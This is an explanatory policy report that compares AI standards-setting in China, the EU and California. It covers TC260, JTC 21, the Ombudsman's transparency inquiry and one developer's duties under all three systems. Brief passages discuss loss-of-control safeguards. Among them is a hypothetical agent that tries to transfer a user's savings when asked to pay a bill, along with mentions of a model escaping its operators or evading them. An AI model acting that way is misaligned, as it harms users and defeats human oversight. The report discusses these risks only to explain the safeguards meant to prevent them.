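| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |

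The final text, in City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), mentions standards only in Article 6, which says that the state will promote their development. It names no specific standards and does not require providers to follow any.

TC260 is nevertheless writing a mandatory standard for these services, with a basic and an enhanced level. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports that the drafters had to revise it substantially to match the final rules and expected it to be published in April 2027, nine months after the rules took effect. If companies get as long to prepare as they did for GB 45438-2025, the standard will not apply until about October 2027.

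Until then, providers must carry out safety assessments without a dedicated standard. The rules list what an assessment must cover, including how well the service recognises a user in crisis, but they don't define a passing result. Providers are still better off than they were in 2023, because some of the new duties, such as the two-hour reminder, are precise enough to follow without a standard.

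The standard could also settle which services the rules cover. The final rules exclude customer service, work assistants and educational services, but only if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. Singer and Sheehan describe a test that Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of TC260, proposed for the draft rules. A conversation would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions:

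- The system is actively recognising the user's emotions.
- The results affect its answers.
- It responds in a structured, empathetic style.

Under this test, a work assistant that detected a user's frustration and gave shorter answers would meet the first two conditions. Many ordinary assistants could therefore fall under rules meant for AI companions, unless the standard also defined "continuing" narrowly.

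Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which applies only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. This amount is negligible for a large provider. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, and app stores must reject or remove apps that break the rules, so the risk of losing access to users is a much stronger deterrent than the fine.

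### Severe risks and AI agents

None of the main Chinese documents on severe risks from advanced models is binding. A planned standard on AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, will be mandatory but covers only part of the subject.

| Document | Date | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Commitments of Chinese companies | December 2024 | None |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | July 2025 | None |
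| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | None |
| TC260 practice guide on using agents | July 2026 | None by itself |
| Standard on the security of agent applications | In drafting, April 2026 | Binding once in force |

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 under the CAC's guidance. It covers nearly 30 risks, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). One is that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical or missile weapons, and the framework recommends keeping sensitive material on these subjects out of training data. To guard against loss of control, it recommends that people make the final decision at critical stages and that systems have "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. These are general aims with no pass marks like those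 for chatbot answers.

The framework also sorts risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the level depends on how intelligent a system is and on where and how widely people use it. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help turn this grading into a national standard.

China Daily (2025) reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the framework a "major leap". In his view, its main aim had shifted from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The CAC published his commentary on its website, which suggests that it approves of this reading.

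Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the US does with the NIST framework. They point out that TC260 drew up a plan for standards four months after the first version of China's framework appeared in September 2024, and that some of the planned standards, on labelling, soon took effect. But the CAC had already released a draft of the labelling rules that September, so the framework may have had little influence on them. TC260 also left the paragraph on severe risks, which covered weapons and self-copying AI, out of GB/T 45654-2025. The speed of the labelling standards is therefore weak evidence that rules on weapons or loss of control will follow quickly.

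The Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. The framework is voluntary for developers and resembles those of Western companies. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards, and one that crosses a "red line" should not be developed or deployed further. When the laboratory tested recent models, it found that none had crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

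In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour and to be more open about safety, but nobody can penalise a company for breaking these promises.

The laboratory's ideas can now reach national standards through its director, Zhou Bowen. In spring 2026, TC260 set up a working group on AI security and made him its chair. According to SESEC, the group's agenda includes two mandatory standards, one for human-like services and one for agents.

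The CAC proposed the standard for agents, and China Mobile is leading the drafting. It would cover agents on phones, computers and in the cloud, and would require:

- controls on which tools and permissions an agent may use
- human intervention in high-risk operations
- activity logs
- an emergency shutdown

If a user asked an agent to pay an electricity bill and it tried to transfer all of the user's savings, such a standard would require the agent to wait for a person to intervene and to let someone shut it down. This would make part of the framework's advice on human control compulsory. The standard would limit what an agent may do in use, but it would not require developers to test whether the underlying model can design a weapon or evade its operators.

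Some participants in the drafting objected that the technology is immature, that early rules could slow innovation and that the definition of an agent is unclear. The last objection is the strongest, because a company that misjudged whether its product was an agent could sell something the law bans.

While the standard is being prepared, TC260's secretariat is publishing practice guides. TC260's draft guide on AI applications (2026) describes such guides as technical documents that explain standards and offer guidance. One helps individuals and organisations to assess, deploy and retire agents safely, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. In late July 2026 TC260 opened a two-week consultation on another, about the security of interactions between agents (Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation*).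 These guides are voluntary, but TC260-003 was also voluntary before it became the basis for filing.

### TC260 and the industry ministry

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which both promotes and regulates the AI industry, set up its own AI standards committee in December 2024. The committee deals more than TC260 does with technology and industrial use, including testing, datasets and computing infrastructure.

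The ministry's committee writes industry standards, which under the Standardization Law are always recommended and are meant for subjects that have no recommended national standard. If the ministry wanted a mandatory AI standard, it would have to propose a national one, as the CAC did for agents.

Robots are one area where the ministry has taken the lead. In spring 2026 it published a plan for standards on humanoid robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. The law firm Han Kun (2026) writes that the plan addresses physical safety and responsibility for AI in the real world.

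The two sides also work together. The ministry and the CAC's party office jointly issued the 2024 guide to AI industry standards, translated in CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). The secretariat of TC260, the committee that writes the CAC's standards, is the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which belongs to the ministry, according to CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2021).

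Their subjects can still overlap. A household robot that offers companionship could come under both the ministry's robot standards and TC260's standard for human-like services. If the two conflicted, the Standardization Administration would have to work with the departments concerned to resolve the conflict or refer it to the State Council's coordination body.

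## Who takes part in drafting and who can read the result

In China, the state oversees the committees that write AI standards. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, but a company that follows one of their cited standards gains a legal advantage under the AI Act. Critics in Europe have therefore asked whose employees write these standards and why people may have to pay to read them.

### Who sits on JTC 21

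CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors business lobbying in Brussels, tried to compile one for *Bias baked in* (2025). Its researchers found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then adding those whom others had named in posts or conference profiles. The last row of the table is what remains after subtracting the groups they counted.

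| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society organisations | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory counts both companies and consultancies as industry, and concludes that industry holds 55% of the seats it could identify. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Microsoft and IBM had four representatives each, while most European companies had one.

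The sample is incomplete, and the researchers could not confirm every person's membership. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, reports that JTC 21 has more than 300 experts, so the count may cover less than half of them. Industry's true share could be lower than in the sample, because a consultant looking for clients has more reason to advertise a seat than a civil servant does. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online.

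A survey within JTC 21 in March 2025 gave a different result. The European Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority. The categories may explain part of the difference, because "independents" could include some self-employed consultants whom the campaigners counted as industry. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check the categories or how many experts replied.

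The national committees that decide how each country votes also have many members from industry. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies held more than half of the seats on the French committee and civil society held 4%. On the British committee, two of the 89 members came from civil society. On the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 members came from industry.

A small German firm can join DIN, but a multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. This matters most in the working groups, where experts speak for themselves and the convenor, who chairs the group, judges when they agree. One anonymous expert described hearing people from seven countries make much the same point, and then realising they all had the same line manager.

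### Whether the checks on industry are enough

The Commission replies that standards need detailed technical knowledge, much of which companies have, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. There is some evidence that JTC 21 is short of expertise. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, a set of slides about the standards on data and bias, the working group's convenor, Davenport, asked for more input on managing datasets and marked the clause on measuring bias "help welcomed". A committee without companies would probably have found the work even harder.

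National votes are meant to stop any one interest from controlling a standard. They are a weaker check if the same companies sit on many national committees. CEN and CENELEC have also allowed the delayed AI drafts to skip the final vote. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone with a stake in a draft can comment on it during the public enquiry without joining their national body. But the enquiry comes after the experts have written a full draft, when large changes are harder to make.

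EU law also gives four organisations a right to take part but not to vote. The EU pays them for their work on all standards, not only those on AI.

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group |
| Small Business Standards | Small companies | €1.65 million | Leads the group responsible for quality and risk management |
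| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly observes |

ANEC also co-chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and in April 2025 it held the first meeting of its own task force on AI and consumers. These are influential positions, because a convenor can decide how long a group discusses an objection. But the organisations have few people to attend the many meetings. ETUC's representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting members' comments and attending meetings was a full-time job.

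Better representation would not answer every objection. An engineer can measure how often hiring software wrongly rejects women, but that expertise does not give them the authority to decide what rate society should accept. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that standards bodies seem to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. According to *Standardised bias*, they can either settle such matters themselves, for which they arguably lack legitimacy, or seek a consensus among people with conflicting interests, which may be impossible. JTC 21's drafts avoid part of the problem by letting each provider set the limits, but this leaves the decision to the company selling the software.

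### The European Ombudsman's inquiry

In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to name the experts' employers, make consultants disclose their clients, and release minutes and working documents. It also asked for a better balance of interests.

European Ombudsman Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Commission had denied responsibility for what the standards bodies produce "or the way in which they produce it". She found this hard to reconcile with recent court rulings.

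In February 2026 the European Commission replied that the quotation was incomplete and acknowledged its own central role before, during and after drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

The Commission resisted most demands for openness. It said it had no list of the experts' employers, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each person. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the organisations involved, and the Commission argued that releasing them would harm the two bodies' commercial interests. It also rejected the rules it applies to its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest and would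 therefore exclude companies that develop AI.

That is a good reason not to copy the rule on conflicts of interest, but it does not justify keeping employers' names secret. A Microsoft employee could contribute just as much knowledge if the public knew they worked for Microsoft.

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that the Commission had clarified several points but transparency remained unresolved (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She asked whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open. Her request for more transparency on 27 November is not binding, and it came six weeks after the Commission had cited EN 18286.

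### SC 42, TC260 and NIST

ISO and IEC do not pay the experts that national bodies send to SC 42, so employers usually cover their time and travel. This favours large companies, which can afford to send people to meetings around the world for years. Consumer and labour groups with seats in JTC 21 have no automatic right to join SC 42 and would need roughly twice the resources to follow both committees.

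There are few figures on who attends. Corporate Europe Observatory cites a 2004 study of ISO standards in which companies and consultants made up half of the participants and non-governmental organisations made up 3%. That study does not cover SC 42, which was set up in 2017. In January 2025, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups.

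TC260 chose a faster and more closed procedure for its first generative AI tests. It did not have to invite organisations to help draft TC260-003, and according to SESEC, none of the main drafters was a European company. Before publication, TC260 held several closed briefings where Chinese and foreign companies could question the drafters, but it told companies to email their formal comments instead of making them there. A few foreign companies objected to parts of the draft.

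When TC260 began turning the technical document into a national standard, it issued a call for drafters that was open to foreign companies. By then, providers were already using the document for their filings, so newcomers could propose changes only to existing tests.

Anyone can comment on a NIST draft without paying a fee or belonging to a national body, so a small charity can take part much more easily than at ISO. But NIST holds no vote, so it can reject a comment that most respondents support.

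NIST is also more exposed than ISO to a change of government. In 2025 the White House told it to remove several subjects from its AI Risk Management Framework, and an executive order in 2026 changed the terms it uses. An American president cannot order ISO to delete a clause, because national bodies from many countries would have to agree.

### Whether participation has changed a text

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-documented case in Europe. A participant in both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that there had been "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee who had edited the standard in SC 42 was also JTC 21's editor for it. Other experts objected that it did not fit the Act, and JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line, keep what was suitable and change the rest, which resulted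 in EN 18286.

The large companies did not get the text they reportedly wanted, which is evidence against complete industry control. It is weaker evidence that civil society had influence, because the Commission, which alone can cite a standard, had also judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies welcomed the delay, but offered no proof.

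ANEC's influence is harder to trace. CEN-CENELEC reports that ANEC's experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and argued for clear requirements on consumer protection, but it does not name a clause that they changed. The October 2025 draft includes an example about consulting workers on recruitment software, which a trade union might have proposed. Without the minutes, outsiders cannot tell who proposed it, or whether someone else got a duty to consult weakened to a recommendation.

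After foreign companies objected to TC260-003, China's national standard dropped that document's clauses on unfiled foundation models and chip supply security, both of which could have hurt foreign suppliers. But SESEC does not report which parts the companies objected to, and Chinese developers may have wanted the same changes.

### Standards that people have to buy

National standards bodies sell many of the documents they publish, and the income helps fund their work. For a large company, the price is small compared with the cost of complying, but it is a bigger obstacle for a job applicant who wants to know how a maker of hiring software should have tested its product. If the maker claims to follow EN 18286, the applicant's lawyer needs the text to challenge that claim.

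The EU's Court of Justice has made two important rulings on harmonised standards. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), began when an Irish builder sued its supplier over stone that had damaged a new youth centre. The contract relied on an Irish version of a harmonised standard, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret that standard. The EU court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference. It also expected the Commission to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail.

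In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower EU court agreed. The Court of Justice overturned that ruling, holding that people's interest in reading the standards outweighed the commercial interests because the standards were part of EU law. It did not decide whether copyright can protect standards.

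The European Commission accepts that it must now disclose harmonised standards, but only after citing them. On that reading, people in the EU have been able to request EN 18286 since the Commission cited it on 14 October 2026. They cannot use the ruling to obtain the seven other main AI drafts or ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission has not cited any of them under the AI Act.

The Commission also argues that minutes and experts' contributions are not part of EU law, so the ruling gives no right to see them. The European Ombudsman points out that the Court took no position on such documents. A future ruling could still open them to the public.

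Because of this timing, a small company that wants to prepare before citation may have to buy a draft that later changes, and the public can read the law for free only after the drafters have made their choices. The enquiry partly makes up for this if people hear about it in time.

The Commission's October 2026 proposal to speed up standardisation would put standards developed under EU law into free online collections, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. It would also strengthen the standards bodies' duties to include small companies, academics, civil society and public authorities. About 3,650 of Europe's 27,000 standards would become free, Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* reports. If Parliament and the member states approve the plan, the work that sales of standards now support may need other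 funding.

### Free texts in China and the United States

China's Standardization Law requires free public access to mandatory standards, including GB 45438-2025 on labelling, and encourages it for recommended ones. Chinese editions of international standards are generally harder to obtain for free, because ISO and IEC hold rights in the original texts. Chinese national standards usually name the organisations and people who drafted them, whereas JTC 21's rules make it difficult to name drafters.

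NIST publishes its drafts and final documents free online, so a reader can compare two versions of the AI Risk Management Framework and see what a new government has removed. Company safety frameworks are also free, but some of the standards they mention are not. Readers can see OpenAI's statement that ISO/IEC 42001 "informed" its approach, but may have to buy the standard to judge what that means.

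## One developer under three systems

A company that works in several countries may have to satisfy all three systems at once. For example, an invented Californian developer offers the same chatbot in California, the EU and China. It used 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train its model and earns $2 billion a year, so it is a large frontier developer under SB 53. The training compute is also well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the company has signed the EU code of practice. Employers in the EU use the chatbot to rank job applicants.

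The Chinese part of the case is the least realistic, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. American policy can also restrict access. In June 2026 the US government blocked non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS.

### Four sets of duties

The AI Act regulates the use of AI in hiring separately from the model. If the developer advertises its chatbot for hiring, it is the provider of a high-risk system. If it sells only a general assistant and an employer turns that into a hiring tool, Article 25 makes the employer the provider. The developer must then give the employer the necessary information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Many developers will probably rule them out in their terms. The table assumes that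 this developer advertises a hiring version and therefore has four sets of duties.

| | California | EU, the model | EU, the hiring system | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the rules | The developer and its frontier models | The model | The product sold for hiring | The public service and its content |
| Main concern | Catastrophe | Systemic risk | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Social order and individual rights |
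| Main document | Published safety framework | Safety and Security Framework, Model Report | Technical documentation, declaration of conformity | Safety assessment report |
| Who checks | Attorney General, after a suspected breach | Outside evaluators in most cases, AI Office | The developer, then national authorities | Local cyberspace office and CAC, before launch |
| Standard or code | The developer's choice | Code of practice | EN 18286, with other standards unfinished | GB/T 45654-2025 |
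| In force | January 2026 | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | December 2027 | August 2023, current tests since November 2025 |

Only China requires the developer to complete a procedure with the authorities before launch. The EU's AI Office receives the Model Report by the release date but does not approve the model.

### What the developer can reuse

The next table shows which evidence would help under each set of rules. The entries are inferences from the rules, since no regulator appears to have published such a comparison.

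| Test or record | California | EU, the model | EU, the hiring system | Chinese filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of help with biological weapons | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Security measures for model weights | Yes | Yes | Partly | Little |
| Investigation of a serious incident | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Records of training data | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Test for bias in ranking applicants | No | Little | Yes | No |
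| Chinese question banks and scores | No | No | No | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Background | Background | Starting point | Background |

The weapons trial is the best example of a test that serves two systems. The developer should design it for the EU code, because the code has stricter conditions on evaluators' time, tools and access, and a trial designed only for California might not satisfy the AI Office. The developer can then use the results for its Californian framework and for its reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, a large developer must normally send that office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, as Kodama and Chen explain.

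California's requirements and the EU's are compatible here partly because some of the same people worked on both. Yoshua Bengio supported California's failed SB 1047 and then chaired one of the working groups for the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for the code and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. CSIS compared nine frontier AI texts, none of them Chinese, including six American state bills, the EU code and the Seoul commitments. All nine require or promise a written safety framework that is at least partly published, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks.

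An incident investigation also serves both systems, but the reporting duties differ. If thieves copy the model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer has five days to tell the AI Office. It need not tell California, where such a theft must be reported only if it leads to death or injury. If the model escapes its operators' control and someone dies, the developer has ten days to report in the EU and 15 in California. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable American authority within 24 hours. The developer could write one account of the causes and send it by the earliest deadline, but would still need a lawyer to work out who should receive it.

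Neither of the two tests for discrimination can replace the other. The Chinese test checks the chatbot's answers for discriminatory content, while the hiring system needs evidence of how the chatbot ranks people. The developer could submit 400 CVs twice, once with men's names and once with women's. If the chatbot shortlisted 120 of the "men" and 96 of the "women", the rates would be 30% and 24%, although the CVs were identical except for the names. The same chatbot might still answer every question about equality at work faultlessly and pass the Chinese test.

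The Chinese scores are of almost no use elsewhere. The assumption that the developer sells the same chatbot everywhere may also be wrong, because the Chinese pass mark applies to unfiltered output and the developer might have to train a separate version for China to meet it. A test of one version would then be weaker evidence about the other, even on a subject that interests both authorities.

### Why the evidence fits so poorly

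Each set of rules covers something different. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines an organisation, while the EU's hiring rules apply to a product, its code of practice to a model, and the Chinese tests to what a public service produces. California's and the EU's rules on frontier models also cover different models. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models exceeded California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen others fell between that and the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. These are outside estimates and may omit many recent models. In China, whether a service needs a filing depends on its possible influence on public opinion, so even one that uses a small model may need one.

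The rules also address different harms. A chatbot that unfairly rejected a thousand women would fall outside California's SB 53. One that helped a novice grow a dangerous virus could pass every test for a Chinese filing, and one that freely criticised the Communist Party could meet all the European requirements. The EU's draft AI Act followed its usual model for product laws but referred to fundamental rights far more often than such laws do, according to *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

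The hiring duties begin later than the others, and the European standard on bias is unfinished. The company may therefore have to repeat a bias test it runs in 2026 if the test doesn't match the final standard.

The three systems also have no shared test for dangerous capabilities. The developer can use its weapons trial for both California and the EU because neither prescribes a method. This also means that two developers can run quite different trials and both comply. China prescribes its tests in detail, but they do not cover weapons.

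### Mapping tables

A mapping table, or "crosswalk", lists the clauses of one document beside the closest clauses of another. NIST publishes several for its AI Risk Management Framework, including some for ISO/IEC standards. A table might match the NIST function "govern" with the ISO/IEC 42001 clauses on leadership and AI policy, and "measure" with the clauses on monitoring and evaluation. The developer could then file one policy under both a NIST function and the matching ISO/IEC clauses.

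This saves paperwork, but matching headings do not show that two requirements are equally strict. West and colleagues noted a gap in the literature on how technical controls compare, and those controls matter more for this developer than the headings. A test limit for hiring software has no real counterpart in the NIST framework, even if the surrounding clauses match.

By late 2026, mapping tables had made it easier to follow several voluntary documents, but they had not led California, the EU or China to accept evidence of compliance with another system's rules. Annex ZA of EN 18286 is also a mapping table. It has legal weight because the Commission cited the standard, but it maps the standard only to EU law.

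### The World Trade Organization's rule

Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade, members must base their technical regulations (compulsory rules on products) on international standards. Legitimate objectives that can justify departing from a standard include national security, preventing deception and protecting human health or safety. A regulation that follows an international standard for one of these purposes is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

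In theory, the US could use this rule to argue that the EU should have accepted ISO/IEC 42001. It would first have to show that the agreement applies, which is uncertain because the agreement covers goods and an online chatbot may count as a service, for which WTO law has no equally strong duty. The US would then have to show that the standard could achieve the EU's aims. In a 2002 dispute over which fish could be sold as sardines, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the complaining country must prove that the international standard is effective and appropriate. Peru, the complaining country, did so and won. ISO/IEC 42001 would be harder to defend, for the reasons that led JTC 21 to write its own standard.

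The rule helps least on the subjects where the three systems differ most, such as "core socialist values" and what level of help with weapons is dangerous. No international standard covers either subject, so a government has none on which to base its requirements.

The agreement is more useful as a source of early information about planned rules. A government planning a technical regulation that departs from international standards and may significantly affect trade must notify the other members and let them comment. Members can also raise concerns in a committee. Azevedo (2025), an article on how the agreement could reduce the fragmentation of AI rules, focuses on these procedures and on the use of international standards. By late 2026 no WTO panel appeared to have ruled on an AI law. A ruling might not settle a dispute, because the losing government can often block it by appealing to the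 Appellate Body, which stopped functioning in 2019.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on the Hiroshima code, a code of conduct listing 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. At their request, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, created a questionnaire in which companies describe how they carry out the actions. The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. A simpler version of the questionnaire followed in May 2026, and companies submitted 31 reports between June and September, according to *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026). More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version. The OECD has since moved the cut-off for its next analysis from 1 September to 15 January 2027.

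The developer could fill in much of the questionnaire from its EU files. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, mapped the questions to the EU requirements (Ségerie and Salter, 2026, *Bridging frameworks*). It found that 80% of the questions refer to matters that the AI Act or the code covers, and that 58% of those, or about 46% of all the questions, align strongly or partially with the EU requirements. Reuse works mainly in one direction, because completing a Hiroshima report does not count as compliance with the AI Act or any other framework.

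The questionnaire makes companies easier to compare. In *Governing agentic AI*, Russo and Choi (2026) found that 26 of the 31 organisations built or deployed AI agents. Of these 26, 20 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. A regulator or customer could use such figures to ask a company why it was among the 18 that did not describe such an assessment.

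But Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, describe the framework as voluntary, with companies vouching for their own answers and nobody verifying them. They studied public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found no common pattern in how the companies disclosed AI risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination and 15% acknowledged the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The sample leaves out several leading developers that were not listed on a stock exchange. The researchers recommend that companies state which risks they face and which safeguards address each one. Answers in that form would be much more useful to an authority in another country.

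### The network of government AI institutes

Ten governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

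The new name reflects narrower work. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agreed that evaluators should state what a test is for, report uncertainty and let others repeat the test. They did not agree on whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, or on how to test a complete AI system rather than a model alone.

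Their first joint guidance appeared in July 2026, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests, and it builds on NIST's draft AI 800-2. An evaluator testing the developer's model with biology questions could use it to check that the questions are hard enough and have not leaked into the training data, and to adjust prompts so that the score reflects the model's real ability. The guidance notes that the EU code requires valid and reproducible evaluations, so following it could help the developer meet that requirement.

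However, the guidance excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents and trials that measure how much a model helps people. A developer needs all three to judge whether its chatbot could assist a biological or cyber attack. The network has therefore improved a common method for the easier tests but has not produced a shared test for dangerous capabilities. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members will pay particular attention to agents next.

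The members also have national interests. NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI, the American member, would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act gives the guidance any legal effect.

A separate group of 22 countries and the European Commission met online on 28 October 2026, where Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot in which countries would agree on common categories for AI incidents and exchange reports securely (CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*). Common categories would help the developer if its weights were stolen, but it would still face different legal deadlines unless legislators changed them.

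### The Seoul standards summit

ISO, IEC and the UN agency ITU held a joint summit on AI standards in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. It followed a first summit in New Delhi in 2024. ISO expected more than 300 participants from 65 countries (*International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit*, 2025), but ITU reported about 270 from 49 (*Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025*, 2026).

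The three organisations issued a Seoul Statement with four commitments:

- to consider how AI interacts with people and society when they develop standards
- to deepen understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other
- to strengthen an inclusive community for developing and applying standards
- to work with companies and governments on training and other support

The second commitment concerns one of the main reasons Europe wrote its own standards. If future SC 42 standards required the protection of individuals, JTC 21 might be able to adopt more of them. But the statement sets no deadlines, names no standard to revise and does not mention dangerous capabilities.

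A year later, there was no public sign that the statement had changed an AI standard or a legal requirement. The organisations' most useful joint product for a compliance team is a database of more than 700 AI standards and technical reports, which predates the summit. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* describes it. The developer can use the database to find standards, but not to learn whether an authority will accept them.

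### Whether the systems should converge

Some of these differences are legitimate, because the systems protect different things. A European job applicant needs evidence about bias whether or not the model could help build a weapon. California's legislature can reasonably write a law that covers only catastrophes and leave discrimination to other laws. The WTO agreement likewise lets members depart from an international standard for a legitimate objective. Different rules also let governments learn from one another. CSIS describes American states as test beds whose experience could inform a federal law, and Illinois's experience will soon show whether compulsory audits work.

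A government has the right to choose its own aims, but not every aim is acceptable. Tests that penalise criticism of a ruling party protect the party more than the public. An international standard that respected human rights, as promised in the Seoul Statement, could hardly include such tests.

Different aims also don't justify different ways of measuring the same thing. Whether a model helps a novice plan a biological attack doesn't depend on which authority asks. The developer could run one well-designed trial and report the result with its uncertainty, and each authority could then apply its own limit. China might also be interested in such a trial, since the Shanghai laboratory already tests models for biological and chemical risks.
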